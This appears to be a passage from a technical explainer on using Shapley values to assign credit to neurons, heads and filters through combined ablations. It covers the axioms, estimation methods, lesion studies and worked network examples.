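Efficiency allows a Shapley value to be read as a share of the total. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a small network that scored 337 on average in the arcade game Space Invaders. They interpret a unit's value of 80 as 23% of the network's performance. That percentage is exact only if the network scores zero with every unit ablated. Ghorbani and Zou likewise write the total as V(N), but their formula distributes V(N) − V(∅). The difference matters for measures such as accuracy, because even a fully ablated network can get some answers right by chance.

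Symmetry requires A and B to get equal credit. It rules out, for example, giving all 6 points to A just because A is in an earlier layer.

The null-player axiom gives a value of zero to a neuron whose weights are all zero, but a unit with a value of zero may still affect the score. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help if both are present or both absent, and do harm if only one is present. Suppose the score is 1 in the first two cases and 0 otherwise. Each neuron lowers the score by 1 when it is added first and raises it by 1 when it is added second, so both have a Shapley value of zero, although ablating either one alone drops the score from 1 to 0. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that the values cannot all be zero if adding a unit never lowers the score and the score is not constant.

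Additivity lets researchers combine results from different inputs. A head's value for the average logit difference over many sentences is the average of its values for the individual sentences. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that several hospitals could each compute neurons' values on their own private test data and share only the results. To find filters that made Inception-v3 vulnerable to deliberately altered images, Ghorbani and Zou used the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on normal images. By additivity, a filter's value for that score is its value for the attack minus its value for accuracy, so a filter could rank highly by helping the attack or by hurting accuracy. The axiom covers only sums, so Shapley values for a logit difference can't be converted into values for a probability, which is a curved function of the logit difference.

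### Efficiency is not additivity

Efficiency and additivity are easy to confuse because both involve sums. Efficiency adds the values of all the units for one score, while additivity adds the values of one unit for different scores. Fakhar and Hilgetag list three axioms and use "additivity" to mean efficiency, the requirement that the values add up to the network's performance. *Circuit Fingerprints* uses the word the same way. Ghorbani and Zou list symmetry, null player and additivity, and include efficiency only by calling the Shapley value a "partition" of the score. Dixit and colleagues state all four axioms separately.

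Shapley's own list also had three axioms. According to Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, the first said that if a set of players determines every payoff by itself, the values of those players must add up to what they earn together. This covers both the efficiency and null player axioms, since it leaves nothing for players outside the set.

No three of these four conditions are enough to determine the Shapley value. Without efficiency, the single-unit effect would satisfy the other three. It treats interchangeable units alike, gives zero to a unit that does nothing, and is additive because it is a difference between two scores. Without additivity, a rule that divides the total equally among all units that ever change the score would satisfy the other three. In the five-unit network, that rule would give every unit 2.4 points, even though C alone produces 4.

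### Why only one rule fits

Ghorbani and Zou prove that the rule is unique by adapting Shapley's argument, which breaks a complicated score into simple ones. Let R be a set of units, and let the simple score w(R) be 1 if every unit in R is intact and 0 otherwise. The axioms allow only one way to divide this score. Units outside R never affect it, so they get zero. Units inside R are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. By efficiency those shares add up to 1, so each unit in R gets 1/|R|.

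Any score is a sum of such simple scores, each multiplied by some number, plus a constant if V(∅) is not zero. For the five-unit network,

V = 6w(A) + 6w(B) − 6w(A,B) + 4w(C) + 2w(D,E)

The negative term is there because w(A) and w(B) count the 6 points twice when both units are intact. In general, the multiplier for a set R is

c(R) = the sum, over all subsets T of R, of V(T) × (−1)^(|R| − |T|)

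For the pair A and B, this is V({A,B}) − V({A}) − V({B}) + V(∅) = 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6. By additivity, a unit's value for V is the sum of its shares of the separate terms:

φ(i) = the sum, over all sets R that contain i, of c(R)/|R|

A gets 6 from the first term and loses half of 6 to the third, which leaves 3. C gets 4, and D gets half of 2. These are the same values as before, but they come from the axioms, without using orders. The multipliers also measure interactions, which are useful for giving credit to groups.

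*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine a game's Shapley value even if they hold only for its subgames and for sums and differences of those subgames. For a network, a subgame is the same network with some units permanently ablated. This answers the objection that the proof relies on scores, such as w(A,B), that have no connection with the network being studied. Additivity can also be replaced by the requirement that a unit's credit depend only on its own marginal contributions. Efficiency and symmetry are then enough to single out the same rule.

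### What the Shapley value adds to a single-unit effect

If two units, P and Q, are together worth 6 points, each might contribute 3 points independently, either one might be enough for all 6, or the network might need both.

| Network | Score with only P or only Q | Single-unit effects of P and Q | Shapley values of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Either is enough | 6 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
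| Both are needed | 0 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |

The Shapley values are identical in all three networks, so we cannot use them to identify which network we have. The single-unit effects differ, but they are ambiguous too. Effects of 0 and 0 could come from two units that do nothing, and effects of 6 and 6 could come from two independent units that each contribute 6.

Both measures together settle the matter. If a unit's Shapley value is larger than its single-unit effect, the two units are redundant. If it is smaller, they show synergy. With only two units, the Shapley value is the average of what a unit adds alone and what it adds to the other, so we can even work out what P adds alone:

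2 × Shapley value − single-unit effect

This is 2 × 3 − 0 = 6 in the network where either unit is enough, and 2 × 3 − 6 = 0 in the one that needs both.

In larger networks, a unit's single-unit effect and Shapley value can be equal even when it interacts with other units, though a difference between them still shows interaction. Suppose a network scores 2 points if G or H is intact and another 2 if G and K are both intact. Removing G alone loses 0 points from the first part and 2 from the second, while G's Shapley value is 1 from each part. Both measures total 2, although G is redundant with H and has synergy with K.

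### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, also averages a unit's marginal contributions but gives every coalition the same weight:

β(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [V(S with i) − V(S)]

This is the average result if we toss a coin for every other unit to decide whether to ablate it. For the five-unit network, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same. For example, A adds 6 points in the half of coalitions that lack B and nothing in the rest. The two rules can differ once three or more units interact. The next table shows the value of each unit in a group of three that is worth 6 points in total.

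| Units needed for the 6 points | Single-unit effect | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Sum of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Any two of the three | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| All three | 6 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The Banzhaf values add up to less than 6 in two cases and to more than 6 in the other, so the rule is not efficient. But they distinguish the first two networks, which the single-unit effect and the Shapley value cannot do even together.

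The Banzhaf value is a poor measure of credit for heavily duplicated units. If any one of ten units is enough for the 6 points, each has a Shapley value of 0.6 but a Banzhaf value of only 0.012, because a unit adds something only to the one coalition out of 512 that contains none of the other nine.

In a large network, the equal weights also concentrate the average on coalitions with about half of the units intact, because most coalitions are about this size. Ghorbani and Zou found that ablating around 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random was enough to ruin its performance. The Banzhaf value of a filter would therefore almost entirely measure what the filter adds to a network that has already failed. The Shapley value gives about a tenth of its weight to coalitions with at least 90% of the filters intact.

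Dropping the efficiency requirement leaves a family of rules called semivalues. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes them as weighted averages of marginal contributions, where a coalition's weight depends only on its size. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are semivalues, as is the single-unit effect, which puts all its weight on the largest coalition.

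Researchers disagree about how much efficiency matters. *Beta Shapley* (2021), which assigns credit to training examples rather than units, argues that machine learning does not need it, because multiplying every value by the same number changes the total but not the ranking. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), also about training data, shows that the Banzhaf value is the semivalue most robust to noise in the scores. This robustness helps a lot when each score comes from training a new network, because training involves chance. It matters less for ablation, where the weights stay fixed and the same inputs always give the same score, unless the replacement values or test inputs are random. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) cites experiments in which requiring efficiency made results worse.

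*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) takes the opposite view, that efficiency is the essential axiom for explanation because it ties the values to the quantity being explained. Whether to require efficiency depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to delete the least useful filters needs only a ranking, but someone who claims that a head accounts for a quarter of a behaviour needs values that add up to the whole.

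Despite the argument about rescaling, Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank units differently, because one is not a constant multiple of the other. If any one of three units is enough for 6 points and a fourth unit independently adds 1.8, the fourth ranks last by Shapley value (1.8 against 2 for each of the others) and first by Banzhaf value (1.8 against 1.5). *Beyond Shapley Values* also points out that the axioms govern only how a rule combines the scores of coalitions, so no choice of rule can make up for a badly chosen score.

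## How can Shapley values be estimated for thousands of neurons?

The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small form 2¹² = 4,096 coalitions, few enough to score them all and compute exact Shapley values. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, which form 2¹⁷²¹⁶ coalitions, a number with 5,183 digits, so researchers have to estimate the filters' Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

### Why exact calculation is hard

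Some sums with 2ⁿ terms have a shortcut. We found the values for the five-unit network without listing its 120 orders, because its score splits into simple parts. Complexity theorists have shown that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist even for a single neuron.

A neuron that outputs 1 if its intact inputs add up to at least some threshold, and 0 otherwise, works like a weighted vote. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) proved in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* that counting the orders in which a given voter tips the result is #P-complete. #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions, and a fast method for any #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

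Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, study a score that is closer to a modern neuron:

V(S) = max(0, sum of the inputs in S − t)

A rectified linear unit, a common type of neuron, with positive inputs and a threshold t outputs the amount by which the sum of its inputs exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. Haris Aziz showed that computing its Shapley values is #P-complete. Yamazaki and Matsui later showed that even a yes-or-no question about one of the values is NP-complete. Their proof uses a well-known puzzle, which is to decide whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose one input is 1, the others are even numbers, and t is half the total, rounded up. The Shapley value of the input of 1 is then exactly 1/2, unless the other inputs can be split equally, in which case it is lower. For example, it is 1/2 if the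 others are 2, 2 and 6, which can't be split equally, and 5/12 if they are 2, 4 and 6, which can (2 + 4 = 6). A fast way to compute the Shapley value would therefore solve the puzzle quickly in every case, which no known method does.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for several kinds of whole network. It credits input features instead of neurons, and some of its results hold even when a missing feature takes a fixed value. The units in one layer are the inputs to the rest of the network, so the same difficulty should arise when a researcher credits a layer's units using zero or mean ablation.

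All of these results concern exact answers in the worst case, so they don't rule out good estimates. Yamazaki and Matsui prove that random sampling efficiently estimates the Shapley values for the neuron they study.

### Sampling orders

The standard method follows the definition of the Shapley value but uses only some of the orders:

1. Put the units in a random order and score the intact network.
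2. Ablate the first unit and score the network again. The drop is that unit's marginal contribution to the units that remain.
3. Leave that unit ablated, ablate the next one, and continue until none are left.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each unit's contributions.

Ablating units gives the same average as restoring them, because the reverse of a random order is also a random order. One pass through n units gives one contribution for every unit and takes n + 1 evaluations of the score, while measuring each contribution separately would take 2n. The estimates are correct on average for any number of orders, and they always add up to V(N) − V(∅), as the exact values do.

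How many orders are enough? *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true mean. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) uses it to derive the number of orders m needed for one unit:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and r is the range of the unit's contributions. If the score is accuracy, contributions lie between −1 and 1, so r = 2. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, m is about 74,000 orders. Each order takes one evaluation per unit, so a network with 17,216 filters would need about 1.27 billion evaluations, each on a batch of images.

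That guarantee applies to each filter separately. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, we replace 2/δ with 2n/δ, as Yamazaki and Matsui do, which raises the total to about 4.6 billion. An error of 0.01 is also much too large for this network. Its accuracy is 74%, so the average filter has a Shapley value of about 0.74/17,216, or 0.00004. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many orders.

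Hoeffding's inequality holds even for a unit whose contributions jump between −1 and 1. Hardly any filter's contributions vary that much, so methods that account for the actual variation can stop sampling sooner.

### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron ranking* (Adamczewski and Park, 2019) used Shapley values to rank the filters within a layer. Ghorbani and Zou later ranked all the filters of Inception-v3 together. They removed filters by mean ablation and scored the network by its accuracy on a random batch of 128 images. They drew the batches from 25,000 images and kept another 25,000 to test the results. Two shortcuts made the calculation feasible.

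The first, early truncation, ends a pass once accuracy falls below a threshold and gives every remaining filter a contribution of zero. Because Inception-v3 fails once about 10% of its filters are removed at random, this skips about 90% of the evaluations. Some of the network's accuracy is therefore credited to no filter. Ghorbani and Zou give the threshold as 20% in one appendix and 10% in another, so up to 20 of the 74 percentage points could go uncredited.

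Such a rapid collapse also limits the credit that redundant filters can receive, even in an exact calculation. Suppose the network always fails once a tenth of its filters are removed. A filter with no substitute gets credit if it is in the first tenth removed, which happens in one order out of 10. A filter with a perfect substitute gets credit only if both are in the first tenth and the substitute is removed first, which happens in about one order out of 200.

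The second shortcut comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the top 100 filters and didn't need an accurate value for every filter. After each order, their algorithm calculates a confidence interval for each filter's value. It continues to sample a filter only if the 100th-largest estimate lies inside that filter's interval, because otherwise it is already clear whether the filter belongs in the top 100.

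For a filter with t samples, the intervals come from this bound:

error ≤ √(2 × ln(2/δ) × variance / t) + (7/3) × ln(2/δ) / (t − 1)

The first term is small for a filter whose contributions hardly vary, but the second is the same for every filter. With δ = 0.05, the second term alone takes about 86,000 samples to fall to Ghorbani and Zou's tolerance of 0.0001, even for a filter that does nothing.

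On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed roughly 100,000 samples per filter. With the bandit rule, most filters needed fewer than 10,000, although those ranked near 100th needed many more. The two methods' values agreed closely (R² = 0.975, rank correlation = 0.988), which suggests that the bound is very cautious.

For Inception-v3, the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report sampling 3,000 orders and stopping most of them before they had removed 1,500 filters. That is about 4.5 million evaluations, although their paper gives 45 million. Either figure is far below 1.27 billion. But after 3,000 samples the second term of the bound is still above 0.002, more than twenty times the tolerance, so the formal guarantee does not cover this ranking. The evidence for the ranking comes from the effect of removing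 the filters.

### What removing the filters did

| Filters removed from Inception-v3 | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 chosen at random | No change |
| Top 10 by Shapley value | 38% |
| Top 20 by Shapley value | 8% |
| Top 30 by Shapley value | Chance level |

Many of the top 100 filters were in early layers and responded to simple properties such as colour and stripes. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that mattered to a single class. Their score was the share of that class's images that the network recognised. They tested four classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell) and excluded filters that were important to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 filters for a class severely reduced the network's ability to recognise that class but left overall accuracy intact.

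Only the class test compared Shapley values with single-unit effects. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage than removing those with the largest single-unit effects, the largest weights or the strongest responses. However, the results appear only in graphs, without the numbers, and each class had only 25 images for calculating the values and 25 for testing them. This is weak evidence that averaging over coalitions finds important units that single removals miss, which is the claim that matters most here.

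Neuron conductance uses gradients to measure how much of a network's output flows through each neuron as the input changes from a blank baseline to the real image. Computing it took 19 hours, about as long as estimating the Shapley values.

| Test | Shapley value | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance level | 30 | About 60 |
| Carousel accuracy without the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
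| Carousel accuracy without the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Average accuracy on a balanced set of faces after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on normal images after removing filters that attacks exploit (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

The last two rows show attempts to repair a network by deleting filters without retraining. In the first, SqueezeNet had learned to classify gender from photographs of celebrities and was 98% accurate on similar photographs. On a set with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, it was right for only 54.7% of the Black women. Ghorbani and Zou used half of this set to find the filters with the most negative Shapley values, removed them, and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, and accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly. Conductance produced a smaller improvement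 and removed 105 filters, many more than the Shapley method did.

In the other repair, they removed the 16 filters of Inception-v3 that ranked highest for vulnerability to deliberately altered images. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and attacks designed on other networks succeeded 37% less often on average. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew which filters were missing could design a new attack that worked.

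They also tested dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the origin of backup heads in GPT-2 small. They trained a second SqueezeNet while switching off a random half of its filters at each step. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and removing high-ranking filters harmed its performance less, as we would expect if dropout makes filters more redundant. Removing almost half of its filters, starting from the lowest-ranked, did little harm, but removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance. They compared one network of each kind, and the one with dropout was slightly less accurate before any filters were removed (95% against 98%).

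### Is removing the top-ranked units a fair test?

Removing the top units together measures their joint effect, whereas a Shapley value is one unit's share of the total. A ranking can do well on this test without dividing the credit correctly, and which ranking does best can depend on how many units the researcher removes. In the five-unit network, which has a full score of 12, C, A and B have the highest Shapley values, while C, D and E have the largest single-unit effects.

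| Units removed | Score left, by Shapley value | Score left, by single-unit effect |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 8 (without C and A) | 6 (without C and D) |
| Top 3 | 2 (without C, A and B) | 6 (without C, D and E) |

Removing the top two units does more damage under the single-unit ranking, but removing the top three does more under the Shapley ranking. Neither result shows which rule gives credit correctly. To do the most damage with a fixed number of removals, a researcher should search directly for the most damaging set, which need not consist of the units with the highest individual values. Adamczewski and colleagues move toward this with Oracle rank, a benchmark based on the measured performance of whole sets of neurons. This suits their goal of shrinking networks by deleting neurons.

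The random control in the Inception-v3 test is also weak. The top filters tended to be in early layers, which have relatively few filters and feed all later layers. Filters chosen at random from the whole network are mostly in later layers. Removing random filters from the same layers as the top 20 would show how much of the damage came from the particular filters and how much from their position.

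The tests do support the narrower conclusion that Ghorbani and Zou's estimates identified small sets of filters essential to the network's performance on images not used in the ranking. The tests don't show how close the estimates are to the true Shapley values, which researchers can check directly in problems small enough for exact calculation.

### Better estimators

Using each coalition's score to update the estimates for all units at once can improve on plain sampling. This is possible because a unit's Shapley value depends on the scores of both the coalitions that include it and those that do not. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) does this and also groups coalitions by size, so that differences between sizes do not add noise.

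Another way is to sample in pairs. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) tests several ways of choosing orders that balance one another, including following each order with its reverse. In the five-unit network, the order D, B, A, C, E and its reverse give these contributions:

| Unit | D, B, A, C, E | E, C, A, B, D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
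| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging over two of the 120 orders, one the reverse of the other, gives the exact Shapley values. This works whenever units interact only in pairs, because each member of a pair comes first in one of the two orders. When three or more units interact, the result is only an estimate.

The same idea works for single coalitions, if we pair each one with its complement (the units it leaves out). Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. Any score is the sum of an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has the opposite sign:

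odd part of V(S) = [V(S) − V(N without S)] / 2

The even part has no effect on any Shapley value. Sampling in pairs separates it from the odd part, so the estimator can exclude the even part.

The most accurate recent methods fit a simpler model to the sampled scores and compute that model's Shapley values. KernelSHAP, a widely used method from 2017, fits a weighted sum with one number per unit. If it used every coalition, with suitable weights, those numbers would be the exact Shapley values. LeverageSHAP improves the choice of coalitions. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit decision trees, which can represent interactions, and then use sampling to correct the trees' errors. They report errors up to 11 times lower than sampling orders gives. OddSHAP, proposed by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses trees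 to find the important interactions and then fits only the odd part of the score.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods using about 100 evaluations per player. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a percentage of the error from sampling orders.

| Method | Language model, 14 tokens | Image model, 16 patches | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders | 100 | 100 | 100 |
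| LeverageSHAP | 12 | 29 | 28 |
| Trees with correction | 5 | 8 | 21 |
| OddSHAP | 7 | 11 | 5 |

When we sample orders, the mean squared error halves each time the number of orders doubles. A figure of 5 in the table therefore means that sampling orders would need about 20 times as many evaluations to reach the same error.

Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. It did well on most of the decision-tree models but poorly on the two neural networks, where such interactions were strong. Approximations that leave out even more interactions could have the same problem. For example, *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) assigns credit to the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer using only the terms for single heads and pairs. This reduces the number of terms from 4,095 to 78, but the result is reliable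 only if interactions among three or more heads are weak.

Researchers who need only the most important units may want a different estimator. In *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) found that the best methods for estimating every value were not always the best for finding the top few. Their method draws one coalition at random and then takes each unit in turn, adding it if it is absent and removing it if it is present. This measures all the units against nearly the same background, so much of the noise cancels out when we compare two of them. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses the scores so far to choose which coalition to evaluate next.

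Other methods save time by changing the quantity they estimate. *CoKV* (2025) scores attention heads with a "Sliced Shapley value", which uses only coalitions of certain sizes. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids coalitions with few layers left, on the grounds that a language model with so few layers reveals little about what a layer normally does. These restrictions may be sensible, but the results are no longer Shapley values and need not add up to the network's score.

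It is unclear how much of the recent progress carries over to neurons. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated values only for input features, at most 101 at a time. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the tree method to thousands of features and to interactions, and confirms that the correction reliably improves the values of single features. But Inception-v3 needs most of its filters to work, which is not true of every model with many features. Fumagalli and colleagues sample every coalition size equally often, so about 90% of the coalitions would leave Inception-v3 with too few filters. Pairing each coalition with its complement does not help, because the complement of a coalition with 95% of the filters has only 5%. At 100 evaluations per filter, only about 170,000 of the 1.7 million evaluations would involve a working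 network. A researcher could skip most of the others by assuming that they score zero, as early truncation does.

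## What is found when networks are damaged in combinations instead of one unit at a time?

Neuroscientists encountered the limits of single removals long before anyone ablated a language model. Much of what they know about what brain regions do comes from lesions, meaning damage from strokes, surgery or experiments. The effect of a lesion can depend on which other regions still work.

### Second lesions that undo the first

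*Seeing without a Scene* describes a 1960s experiment in which James Sprague removed the visual cortex from one side of cats' brains. The cats then ignored anything on the opposite side of their visual field. Sprague next removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head, from the undamaged side. The cats began to respond to the neglected side again. Cutting the connection between the two colliculi had the same effect.

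Researchers call a second lesion of this kind a paradoxical lesion. According to *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, later experiments reproduced the effect in cats and rats, whichever lesion came first. Human cases are rare. In one, a patient was unaware of things on the left after damage to the right parietal lobe, and a second lesion in the left frontal lobe reversed the problem.

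The usual explanation is that each half of the brain inhibits the other. Damage to one half releases the other, which then suppresses what is left of the damaged half. A second lesion weakens the intact half and lifts the suppression. On this account, the first lesion shows only that the cat needs its visual cortex to notice things on that side when the other half of the brain is intact.

### A method for combined lesions

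In the early 2000s, a group centred on Tel Aviv University began developing ways to assign credit from combined lesions. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, published in 2003, gave each neuron the contribution value that best predicted how a network would perform after several lesions at once. In the group's tests on small networks that controlled simulated creatures, the method predicted the results of combined lesions much better than single lesions did.

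However, values chosen for good prediction do not necessarily divide the total fairly. The group therefore turned to the Shapley value in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, which introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), the calculation described earlier applied to lesions. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004) applied MSA to spatial attention in cats, using both permanent lesions and temporarily deactivated regions. In *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006) extended the method to larger systems, for which they sampled orders instead of using all of them.

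Kaufman and colleagues used the method to analyse experiments in which worms had to find their way to a chemical such as serotonin or biotin. One pair of neurons, called ASE, had the highest value for all four chemicals tested, which matched what the biologists who did the experiments had already concluded. The analysis also gave another pair, ASH, a negative value, meaning that worms did better on average without it. Other experiments had found that ASH helps worms avoid poisons, which would explain why it interferes with approach. For three of the four chemicals, each pair contributed less when the other was intact. These results depend on a statistical model that estimated results for the 225 missing combinations and explained 65% to 80% of the variance in held-out measurements.

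### A network that plays Space Invaders

Artificial networks don't need such a model. Fakhar and Hilgetag used a very small network so they could trace the reasons for any disagreement between single and combined ablations.

An evolutionary algorithm designed the network by adding and removing nodes and links, rather than training a fixed design. The best-scoring network from 32 runs was kept, and it had 19 nodes and 51 links. Twelve input nodes, numbered −1 to −12, received a compressed description of two successive frames of the game. Six output nodes, numbered 0 to 5, stood for the possible actions, with node 0 standing for doing nothing. At each step the agent took the action whose node was most active.

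| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evolved network | 337 |
| Same network, given noise instead of the game | 175 |
| Random actions | 148 |
| Same network, weights shuffled | 129 |

People average 1,652, so the network was a poor player, but it had clearly learned something that ablation could destroy.

Fakhar and Hilgetag first ablated each node and each link alone, running 512 trials of 16 games for each ablation. They ablated a node by cutting all the links into and out of it. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, once with the nodes as units and once with the links, which required about 70,000 different combinations.

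| | Ablated alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Most important nodes | −1 and −9 | 0 |
| Nodes that hinder the network | 4 and −5 | −4 |
| Most important link | from node 0 to itself | from node 0 to itself |
| Link from −4 to 0 | hardly any effect | strongly negative |

The results for node 0 look contradictory. Cutting its link to itself did more damage than any other single ablation. Removing the whole node, which cuts that link and ten others, did almost no damage, yet node 0 had the highest Shapley value of all the nodes.

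### Why the results for node 0 fit together

Node 0 has an inhibitory link to itself and an excitatory link from node −4. With the inhibitory link intact, node 0's activity stays low and the agent moves and shoots. Without it, input from node −4 raises node 0's activity until "do nothing" beats every other action, and the agent stands still while the aliens fire at it. Removing node 0 removes both the inhibition and the input it was counteracting.

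In a simplified version with only these two links, the score is 1 if the agent plays normally and 0 if it freezes.

| Brake | Link from −4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Intact | Ablated | 1 |
| Ablated | Intact | 0 |
| Ablated | Ablated | 1 |

The last two rows show a paradoxical lesion. Cutting the brake ruins the agent's play, but cutting the link from −4 as well restores it. When each is ablated alone, the brake has an effect of 1 and the link has an effect of 0.

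To calculate the Shapley values, we start with both ablated and restore them in each order. The brake adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of ½. The link adds −1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of −½. The two values sum to 0 because the agent plays equally well with both links or with neither. In the full network, too, the brake had a high value and the link from −4 had a large negative one. No single ablation could have shown that the link was harmful, because the brake always neutralises it in the intact network.

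This explains the first two results for node 0 but not the third. The third is arithmetically possible because the effect of removing node 0 from the intact network has a weight of only 1/19 in its Shapley value, so the node can rank first if it helps enough when other nodes are missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute its value to the brake, but their ablations always removed or kept the brake together with the rest of node 0, so node 0 must have helped damaged networks in some other way. Perhaps a node cut off from its inputs still has a constant output. If damage elsewhere had weakened the other five actions, node 0's constant output might have been enough to freeze the agent, whereas the intact node could have kept its output lower. Recording node 0's activity in the coalitions where it contributed most would test this guess.

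Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single ablation changed the correlations between the activities of all the nodes, which a careful experimenter might do to confirm a ranking. The ablations that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, while the Shapley values showed no such relationship. This agreement is only weak support for the single-ablation ranking, because both measurements come from the same ablations of an otherwise intact network and would miss the same things.

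### Interactions between pairs of links

To find out which links interact, Fakhar and Hilgetag compared every pair using a measure that Kaufman and colleagues had also used:

interaction = value of the pair as one unit − value of the first with the second ablated − value of the second with the first ablated

A positive result means net synergy, and a negative one means net redundancy. In the simplified version above, the brake and the link from −4 are worth 0 as a pair. The brake is worth 0 with the link ablated, and the link is worth −1 with the brake ablated, so the interaction is 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1.

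In the full network, this pair had the strongest synergy of all. "Synergy" is a little misleading here, because together the two links achieve nothing that the network could not do without them. The interaction is positive because one link prevents the harm that the other would cause. Evolution could have deleted the harmful link, but instead it added another to counteract it.

A few other pairs were strongly redundant, and most had only tiny interactions. Fakhar and Hilgetag then looked for pairs in which one link lowered the score when the other was missing but raised it when the other was present. They found many, mostly among the synergistic pairs. The count is uncertain because they used only 100 orders for this analysis and examined only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

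The network's weights and links were fixed during these experiments, so paradoxical lesions do not require a brain to rewire itself after damage. Competition between two outputs and a single inhibitory link are enough to produce them. One evolved network with 19 nodes does not show how often larger networks contain this arrangement.

### Contributions to an output with many parts

Many networks produce a sound, a picture or a series of predictions rather than a single number such as a game score. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) calculated a Shapley value for each unit at each moment of a network's output. Each unit's values form a curve, and the curves of all the units add up to the output.

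The first experiment fed 30 sine waves into one artificial neuron. When the neuron added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave itself. When the neuron doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. When it passed the sum through a curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, the contributions were distorted and didn't match the result of passing each wave through the curve separately. With this curve, how much one wave contributes at a given moment depends on how far the others have already pushed the sum.

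In a small recurrent network that had learned to continue a chaotic series of numbers, neuron 32 also made a large contribution to the output despite its almost flat activity, because later steps greatly amplified its small fluctuations. A researcher who looked only for active neurons would have missed it. This shows the risk of recording activity without ablating anything, but it is not in itself evidence against single ablations, which might well have revealed neuron 32's importance too.

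Dixit and colleagues extended the idea to outputs of any shape and to much larger networks. For an image generator, each unit's contribution is itself an image, showing how much the unit raises or lowers every pixel on average. They found that the generator determined the broad features of a picture first and the fine detail last, the reverse of image classifiers, which usually detect simple features in early layers and complex ones in later layers.

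They also compared networks of 200 neurons that classify handwritten digits, trained with and without regularisation, meaning constraints that discourage a network from memorising its training examples. Regularisation concentrated importance in a few neurons. In Ghorbani and Zou's comparison of two SqueezeNets, however, dropout, which is also a form of regularisation, made the network less dependent on its top filters. The two results are compatible if different constraints have different effects. For example, a penalty on large weights favours using fewer neurons, whereas dropout discourages reliance on any single one.

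### The experts of Mixtral

The largest network in the study was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers. Dixit and colleagues treated all 256 experts as units and found some that mattered mainly for particular languages. Removing one standout expert by itself cut the model's average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%.

This result is striking for a model with 255 other experts, but it is the effect of removing just one. Testing the experts one at a time would have revealed it in at most 256 tests, far fewer than a Shapley estimate needs.

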